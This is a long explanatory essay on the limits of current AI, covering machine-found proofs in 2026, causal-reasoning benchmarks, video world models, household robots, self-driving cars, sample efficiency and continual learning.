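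On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long satisfiability problems must take to solve, and it published both results for experts to study. The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem requires proving that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean addressed the right problem. They said "we do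 not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

The most famous claim, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is also the best checked. The hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by more than roughly √x · log x. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one.

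Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis also predates the proof by more than a year. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the problem easier. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An error now seems very unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, will take longer to decide because its rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance (Business Standard, *Riemann puzzle*).

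### Is it only recombination?

All the famous proofs whose origins are known build on earlier work. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Buckmaster's work on fluids followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). An academic has suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company denies this.

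The Riemann proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used functions with repeated zeros, which he could detect by differentiating. Whole numbers have no derivative, so Alpöge used a chain of transformations called theta lifts instead. In a note that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with working out that the chain should have about √X steps for a sum of X terms. He wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting, but that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

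If this counts as recombination, so does most human mathematics. The claim that models can only repeat known proofs with small changes has been wrong since at least this autumn. It is still reasonable to suspect that they need a promising line of attack to start from. The mass gap problem would test this, because Witten believes that no earlier work offers a comparable starting point. He guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

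The Riemann proof is also poor evidence about what a model can do alone. Alpöge is an exceptional number theorist who works for the company that makes Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wondered how much of the success came from Alpöge's skill in directing AI and how much from better models and more computation, and guessed that both contributed. OpenAI's October results are better evidence on this point, since a single prompt leaves less room for guidance.

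Models are much worse at explaining their proofs than at finding them. Alpöge released no written version because he thought he couldn't produce anything readable. Rubinstein and three AI systems wrote a 265-page guide within two days, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. One of OpenAI's October proofs simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, but he doubted that anyone understood the proof even weeks later, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article.

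More than two dozen Fields medallists objected in September that the companies' race to solve problems undermines the purpose of mathematics. In their view, an idea becomes part of mathematics only when people understand it and connect it to the rest. They mainly object to what the companies are doing, but they also identify an ability that networks lack, since human mathematicians are expected to make their proofs intelligible.

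### Why mathematics suits these methods

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the attempts, and the proof assistant Lean lets a program score whole proofs as well as final answers. A human marker might miss the mistake in a persuasive but wrong proof, but Lean rejects the proof, so the model gets no reward for it. If every attempt at a problem fails, the developer can start with an easier variant and work up to the original.

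The checker also makes large searches worthwhile, because a search can succeed even when nearly all its attempts are wrong, as long as a machine reliably identifies the correct one. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

Until recently, few proofs existed in a form that Lean could check, because experts took a long time to translate them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. A Meta paper from May claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks but was full of errors. The start-up Axiom Math has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and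 found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Models can therefore check their own reasoning in far more of mathematics than they could a year ago.

### Research without a checker

Little other research comes with such a check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

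Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the judges had answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. The models were also older than the ones that produced the autumn's proofs. Still, the result resembles what Redwood found in software, where agents carried out long tasks but judged their own results badly. An agent that finishes an experiment has no equivalent of a proof checker's kernel to detect an unfair comparison or a trivial finding.

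Kirgis and colleagues at least supplied the questions, and people also posed the problems in OpenAI's October release. To choose a good question, a researcher has to guess whether present methods can answer it, know whether someone already has, and foresee what else the answer would settle, none of which a proof checker does. The Riemann hypothesis was an excellent question because large parts of number theory turned out to depend on it, but nobody could have confirmed that when Riemann posed it in 1859. Training that rewarded good questions would have to score them decades later or use a substitute measure.

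One possible substitute is to count how many known theorems a conjecture would imply or simplify, which a program could increasingly do as more mathematics is formalised in Lean. But this would favour conjectures that tidy up existing subjects over those that begin new ones. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed the more demanding test of training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A success would be hard to dismiss, but a failure would be weaker evidence because there is far less text from before 1911 than today's models need for training.

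## Can they grasp cause and effect and act in the physical world?

Outside mathematics, researchers mostly check ideas by experiment. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, argued that deep learning could not support the causal reasoning this requires because it learns only from correlations. Yann LeCun thinks language models know too little about the physical world because text contains too little about it.

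### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorted questions into three levels. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. For hormone therapy after menopause, the levels look like this:

- Seeing, P(y | x): how common is heart disease among women who take hormones?
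- Doing, P(y | do(x)): how common would it be if doctors gave every woman hormones?
- Imagining otherwise, P(yₓ | x′, y′): would a woman who took hormones and had a heart attack have avoided it without them?

Hormone therapy is also an example of a misleading correlation. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis of observational studies in which women on combined hormones had about a third less coronary heart disease than other women. In 2002, a trial that randomly assigned over 16,000 women to combined hormones or a placebo found 29% more heart disease in the hormone group. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* attributes the earlier correlation to "healthy user" bias, meaning that women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier and to exercise more.

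Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose half of all women are well off, and 80% of them take hormones, compared with 20% of the others. Among the well off, 2.5% of those on hormones get heart disease and 2% of the rest do. Among the others, the figures are 7% and 6%. Hormones raise the risk in both groups. But women on hormones are mostly well off, so only 3.4% of them get heart disease, compared with 5.2% of women not on hormones. To find the effect of giving hormones to everyone, one has to average over the whole population:

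P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Here z is whether a woman is well off. The formula gives a disease rate of 4.75% if every woman takes hormones and 4% if none does, so hormones do harm. The formula works only if z is the only thing that affects both the treatment and the disease, and the data cannot confirm that. A randomized trial avoids the problem because wealth does not affect who gets the treatment.

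Selection may not explain the whole discrepancy. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that most women in the trial started treatment long after menopause, and that younger women may face different risks. Even a perfect trial could not answer the question at the third level, because nobody can observe the same woman's life both with and without the hormones.

Pearl placed deep learning systems that only optimise some property of observed data at the first level of his causal hierarchy, whatever their training objective. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) later supported the general principle with a theorem showing that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels.

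The theorem is sound, but it does not apply to language models in the way Pearl expected, because text describes experiments as well as observations. A model can learn the result of the hormone trial from text. Pearl accepted this in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023). He had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which either of two riflemen would kill the prisoner. After some prompting, it gave the correct answer, that the prisoner would still have died if one of them had not fired.

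He stood by the rest of his criticism. He said ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on another problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations. He put reinforcement learning, which trains on interventions, at "level one and three-fourths" because, he argued, a chess program that had tried two moves could infer nothing about a third. That seems too strict, since chess programs routinely evaluate moves in positions they have never encountered.

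### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to experiment just by studying records of experiments. They generated random systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables affected others. In each record, an expert program first changed every variable in turn, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A transformer-based agent learned to imitate the expert without trying anything itself.

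In the training records, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to maximise E. It ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than correlation-based rules did. The agent still had to intervene during the test rather than only observe.

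Lampinen and colleagues also tested DeepMind's Chinchilla on a verbal task in which it had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It was first given four worked examples in which only two of these features ever mattered. It could then handle cases where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations.

These systems were small and had no feedback loops, so they are much simpler than those in economics or medicine. But the study counters the claim that a passive learner can never get beyond correlations. According to the study, experimental data in a scientific paper remain experimental even when someone reads the paper instead of running the experiment.

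### Causal questions with the cues removed

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a method based on GPT-4 was 97% accurate at identifying which of two named quantities, such as altitude and temperature, affects the other. Most of those answers could have been in the model's training data. CLadder, a 2023 test of over 10,000 yes-or-no questions, is meant to rule out recall of such answers. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) describes its three versions. One uses realistic examples, another adds absurd causes, such as ear shape affecting tar in the lungs, and the third uses nonsense words, as in "zory affects gwet".

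In one CLadder question, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The task is to say whether talent affects effort, and the correct answer is no. Less talented students need more effort to get in, so selection alone produces the correlation. GPT-4 got 70.4% of CLadder right, and 62.1% of its counterfactual questions. Vamosi found that two open reasoning models got 78% and 84% overall, and that having them criticise each other's answers raised both scores by at least five points.

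Newer reasoning models regularly score above 90%, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that these scores probably come from shortcuts. In many CLadder questions, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, got 87% right after training on superficial features of the questions. When the researchers deleted the causal structure and background conditions, five frontier models lost at most 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

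The first deletion is less damaging than it sounds, because a student who lost that part of the question would also compare the remaining probabilities. Beating chance without the numbers is more suspicious, although common sense helps with the realistic questions. In one case, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reliably changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Clarke and colleagues also tested frontier models on CounterBench, a similar test from another group, and all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what guessing would get. This is strange for systems that can do research mathematics. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%, so CounterBench may have shortcuts of its own. Still, a high CLadder score does not guarantee success on a closely related test.

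*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) isolates what makes the third level difficult. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, and an input of 5 produced 12. To work out that an input of 8 would have produced 15, the solver first has to infer that the hidden number is 7. Reasoning models from early 2025, such as o4-mini, were nearly perfect on code questions when the hidden value was given, but got fewer than half right when they had to infer it.

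Open-ended questions are harder to mark. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62%. Another OpenAI model marked the answers, and half the score depended on whether the answer explicitly supported each causal link, which doesn't establish that the link is true. Without scores for human experts, it is hard to know whether 65% is poor.

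Tests that let a model act probably reveal more about the second level. A coding agent is doing a causal experiment when it changes one line, reruns the tests and works out which change broke the program. GPT-6 Astra was also doing causal experiments when it worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more fundamental objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what speakers intend, because its training data contains only the words.

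In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot invent a useful answer.

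This has not held up as a prediction about behaviour, since chatbots readily give advice about bears and sticks. They do have an advantage, because many people have written about bears, whereas the octopus heard only two islanders. Bender and Koller could reply that useful answers still do not amount to understanding, but then their argument would be irrelevant to whether deep learning can do demanding cognitive work.

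Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate, and that text reveals a great deal about those relations. Experiments have given this some support. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activations. When they altered those activations to represent a different position, the network generally predicted legal moves for the new position. The network had built and used a model of the board from the move lists alone, though an Othello board is much simpler than the physical world.

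The argument also applies less and less to current systems. Bender and Koller accepted that images paired with text, or tests that specify what a program should output, would supply information beyond form. Developers now train models on both.

### LeCun's case for learning from video

LeCun agrees that text provides too little information, but he expects a neural network to succeed with a better source. In a 2025 talk he compared the text used to train a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen. The text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes.

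The comparison shows that vision supplies a great deal of data quickly, but a mind may not need all of it, because consecutive moments look almost the same. People who are blind from birth also learn how the world works, though they have touch and movement, which language models lack.

LeCun's best-known example, from Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, is that if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. He said he believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. In the transcript, he was talking about machines that learn purely from text, though people sometimes quote the remark as a claim about all AI.

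Even so, LeCun was wrong, because GPT-4 answered the question easily when it came out in March 2023, as Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Most of its training data predated September 2021, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from the interview. GPT-4 could also take images as input, which may have helped, but GPT-3, which had only text, had already scored about 83% in 2020 on PIQA, a two-choice test about everyday objects. People score about 95%. OpenAI warned that some of the questions might have leaked into GPT-3's training data. Text evidently contains more information about physics than LeCun thought, if only because people so often describe things spilling and breaking.

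LeCun's second argument is about how to learn from video. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A network that predicts pixels, with a penalty for the squared error, does best by drawing a faint ball in both places. Generative models can avoid the blur by sampling one of the possible futures, but they still have to produce every leaf and shadow, most of which are impossible to predict and useless for deciding what to do. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary instead. For video, training works as follows:

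1. The program divides a clip into small blocks and hides many of them.
2. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into vectors, lists of numbers that describe their content.
3. A second encoder, the target encoder, turns the whole clip into vectors.
4. A predictor network receives the first encoder's vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the target encoder's vectors for those blocks.
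5. Gradient descent adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between predicted and target vectors.

There is an easy way to cheat. If both encoders gave every clip the same vector, the predictions would be perfect and worthless. To discourage this, gradient descent leaves the target encoder alone, and its weights slowly follow those of the first encoder:

target weights ← m · target weights + (1 − m) · encoder weights

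with m just below 1. This usually works in practice, but nothing guarantees that the vectors keep the right details. A robot may need to know exactly where the edge of a lid is, even if that detail hardly affects the training loss.

### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is the largest public test of the idea. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the model trained on over a million hours of internet video and then recognised 77.3% of actions correctly on a test of motion understanding. When it had to predict the next action in kitchen videos, its top five guesses included the right one only 39.7% of the time, though this was a leading result.

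Meta then used 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a version that also takes a robot's actions into account. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many short sequences of actions, and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first action, and the system replans from a new camera image. Meta tested the system in laboratories where it had not been trained, and reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere. But *V-JEPA 2* (2025) says that people supplied the subgoals, so the system did not work out for itself that it had to grasp the object before moving it. It was also sensitive to the camera's position.

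LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would begin with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). LeCun gave no date for the company's first model (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In July he was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

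By September, AMI Labs was keeping its progress largely secret, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. V-JEPA 2 therefore remains the main public evidence for LeCun's programme. It is encouraging evidence that predicting features works, but it is far from showing that this leads to human-level intelligence. Rivals have also made progress with the approach he considers wasteful. In August 2025 Google DeepMind showed Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it and keeps it consistent for a few minutes.

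### Physics in video

Psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring how long they stare. Researchers can test a network similarly by comparing its prediction error on a possible and an impossible video. In February 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys test. Pixel-prediction models and language models with vision did little better than chance.

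Four months later, Meta released IntPhys 2, a harder version with more complex scenes. Most models again scored close to chance, while people were almost always right, so the first result did not carry over to these scenes.

Video generators have a related weakness. For Physics-IQ, published in January 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events such as collisions and spills, gave models the beginning of each video, and compared the models' continuations with what actually happened. The best model scored 29.5%, where 100% means matching the real video as closely as two recordings of the same event match each other. OpenAI's Sora scored about 10%, although its videos looked among the most realistic. These models are now old, but in 2026 Liu and Lee found that leading models still could not follow a ball under moving cups, so weak perception of motion has persisted despite much progress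 elsewhere.

### Robots in the home

A robot may fail at a chore because it lacks the skill or because its body is inadequate. One way to tell is to have a person control it remotely. In 2008 Stanford researchers remotely controlled a robot called PR1 as it tidied a living room and fetched a beer. If a person can do a chore through a robot's arms and cameras, the main thing missing is a program that can do the same.

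By this standard, much of the gap comes from learning. The start-up 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot Neo in October 2025. Buyers could let an employee in a virtual-reality headset take over chores the robot could not do. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person was controlling everything she saw it do. Neo took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, which is partly a hardware problem, since the operator had to work through the robot's clumsy hands with little sense of touch.

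Learned control has improved. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a system, π0.5, that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in, though it still made mistakes. Its training data combined robot recordings from about 100 homes with images and text from the web. The web is full of text but has hardly any records of the forces and joint movements involved in folding a towel, so companies have to pay people to produce them, which makes robot data expensive even when the learning method works.

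Robots must also meet a higher safety standard than chatbots, because a mistake such as dropping a pan of boiling water can't be fixed by trying again. Designers limit the risk by making home robots light and weak, which also limits the chores they can do.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a clearer case, because steering, braking and accelerating were never the hard part. In December 2015 Elon Musk told *Fortune* that Tesla would achieve full autonomy in about two years. In 2016 he promised a hands-free drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Ford promised a ride service by 2021 using cars without steering wheels. John Zimmer, Lyft's president, expected autonomous cars to provide most of its rides within five years. None of this happened on time. Ford's partner Argo AI shut down in 2022.

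The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, tracked 21 industry forecasts collected in March 2017. By the start of 2021, the dates of 12 had passed, and none of the 21 had come true. Musk had said in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but there were none. Brooks thought the industry had underestimated unusual situations, including some that are fairly common in city traffic.

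Brooks's own forecasts now look too cautious. He thought no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, and by April 2025 it provided over 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities. Brooks can object that Waymo's staff still advise the cars remotely when they get stuck, since he did not count services with a person in the loop, but the cars do take passengers to their destinations with nobody at the wheel.

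Waymo's service took so long partly because rare situations are hard to learn. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles and billions more in simulation, Transformer reports, but they still do inexplicable things. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

It also takes a long time to show that a self-driving car is safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car had the same rate r, its chance of covering n miles without a fatal accident would be e^(−rn). In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence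 sooner. Waymo's own researchers found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

Cost and caution are now the main reasons driverless taxis don't operate in other places. Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors, and the company maps each new area and tests its cars there before opening service. Tesla is trying to do without the maps and most of the sensors, and when it started its own service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat of every car.

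## Can they learn from few examples and keep learning?

A self-driving car needs far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive. Deep learning has always had low sample efficiency, meaning that it needs a lot of experience to reach a given level of skill. Language models also stop learning when their developers release them. A model's weights normally stay the same however often a user corrects it, so it doesn't get better at a job from month to month as an employee does.

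### How much a child hears

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, and by then they have mastered their native language. Llama 3's reported 15 trillion training tokens, at about 0.75 English words each, exceed that by a factor of

15 trillion × 0.75 / 100 million ≈ 110,000

At the child's rate, hearing that much would take about 1.5 million years. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Llama 3 also learned law, chemistry and programming from its text, and the child learned a lot from sources other than words.

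The figures for driving are similar. Transformer notes that Florida requires learners to complete 50 hours of supervised driving. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles, more than 130,000 times as far. This ratio also overstates how much more practice the cars need, because their mileage includes passenger trips whether or not those trips were needed for training.

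Optimists reply that a 16-year-old starts with a brain shaped by evolution and about 90,000 waking hours of experience, most of them spent watching things move. This must explain part of the gap. However, the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each is only 750 megabytes, less than the weights of a small language model. Evolution may have supplied a good way of learning, but it cannot have stored much detailed knowledge, or any knowledge of cars. An engineer who wants the same efficiency still has to find out what evolution supplied.

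### An Atari game called Frostbite

A central criticism of deep learning in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, is that it needs much more experience than people do to learn a task. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing network practised for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours.

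A person who knows Frostbite can also switch at once to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible or barely beating a friend. The network would have needed retraining to do the same. Lake and colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models of a situation, start with some grasp of objects and other minds, and reuse what they learned on earlier tasks. They hoped to combine these abilities with neural networks rather than abandon the networks.

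In 2021 a system called EfficientZero exceeded the median human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It did so by learning a model of each game and planning with it, much as Lake and colleagues had recommended, but inside a neural network. On Frostbite itself, it still scored less than a tenth of the human score.

### The BabyLM contests

The annual BabyLM contest tests what a network can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues announced it in *Call for Papers* (2023). Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. In 2024 the organisers supplied text that included conversations with children, children's stories and film subtitles.

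The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-BERT, which won both text tracks in 2024, learned to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. It scored 81.2% after training on 10 million words and 86.1% after 100 million, 2.5 points below the human score. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports no higher BLiMP score among the models it reviews, which include the 2025 winners.

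GPT-BERT's score suggests that networks can learn much of English grammar without trillions of words. But Bazin and colleagues point out that the human score is the average for individual raters, and that the raters' combined judgments were 96% accurate. The models also train on the same text repeatedly, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Since 2025 the contest has limited training to ten passes, which still lets a model process a billion words.

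The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Models trained on up to 100 million words scored barely above chance at forming questions. By age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process syntax much as adults do.

Making training conditions more childlike has not consistently helped. Two GPT-2 models, one trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia text, got the same BLiMP score. In 2024, no entry in the track that added pictures beat the organisers' baselines. More computation did help, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules limit words and passes over the data but not computation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*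 (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 contest, which adds Dutch and Chinese.

World knowledge was the clearest failure. On a test of everyday facts about objects and people, the best 2024 entry scored 58.4%, while guessing would score 50%. Large models therefore probably need most of their trillions of words to learn about the world, whereas children can also learn by looking and touching.

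### Learning from the prompt

A trained model can also learn from examples in its prompt without changing any weights, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few sentences in an invented language with their translations, a good model can often translate another sentence. The attention layers draw on everything in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, so the examples change what the network computes for the new sentence. Lake and Baroni's network learned each new grammar this way.

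A network that took trillions of tokens to train can still learn some new things in context from very little data. GPT-6 Astra worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than most people. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit to such models came from the translated sentences rather than the grammatical explanations.

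What a model learns in context is lost when the session ends, unless some software saves it. Long contexts also take a lot of computation. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a context ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, contrast language models with biology. Animals adapt over seconds, hours and years, and evolution works over millennia. A language model has only a long period of training followed by fast inference, which does not change its weights.

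### Why new training erases old skills

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model after release. Continual learning means gaining lasting new skills this way without losing old ones, and neural networks are bad at it. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

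A network with two weights shows why it happens. Suppose that

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and that the network has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with w₁ = w₂ = 1. It now has to learn to answer 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Since x₂ is 0, the new example gives gradient descent no reason to change w₂, so it raises w₁ to 3. The network then gets the new case right but answers 4 to the old one. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would get both right, but training on the new example alone will not find them.

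The network had room for both facts, but the new loss did not include the old one. Developers can fix this by mixing old examples into the new training data, which works if they still have the data and can afford to process it again. Another method, published by DeepMind researchers in 2017, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

total loss = new loss + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

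Here wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ estimates its importance to the old tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A high λ preserves old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of image-sorting tasks, one after another. Its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few little-used units with random ones. This kept the network able to learn new tasks, which is different from remembering old ones.

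### An employee who never improves

In a June 2025 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for the usefulness of language models. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten and could not get them to improve the way his human editors had.

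Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes, a method by which no student would learn to play. When he wrote with a model, it would start to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several paragraphs, but it lost this grasp of his style when the session ended. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, existing models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

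Sutton raised a more fundamental objection in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, where he argued that intelligence means learning to achieve goals from the consequences of one's own actions. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen next, and an unexpected reply does not change its weights. Sutton thought that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be nearly all the way to understanding human intelligence.

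Patel answered that models trained on mathematics do have a goal and detect when an approach is failing. Sutton replied that mathematics supplies its own rules, but an agent has to discover how the physical world works. Patel also argued that people learn by imitation, since nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error.

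Sutton's criticism fits pretraining better than it fits reasoning models, which are also trained with reinforcement learning that scores their own attempts. But that learning normally stops at release too. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about their new company, Oak Lab, Sutton argued that the world is too complex for any training to cover in advance. Javed gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

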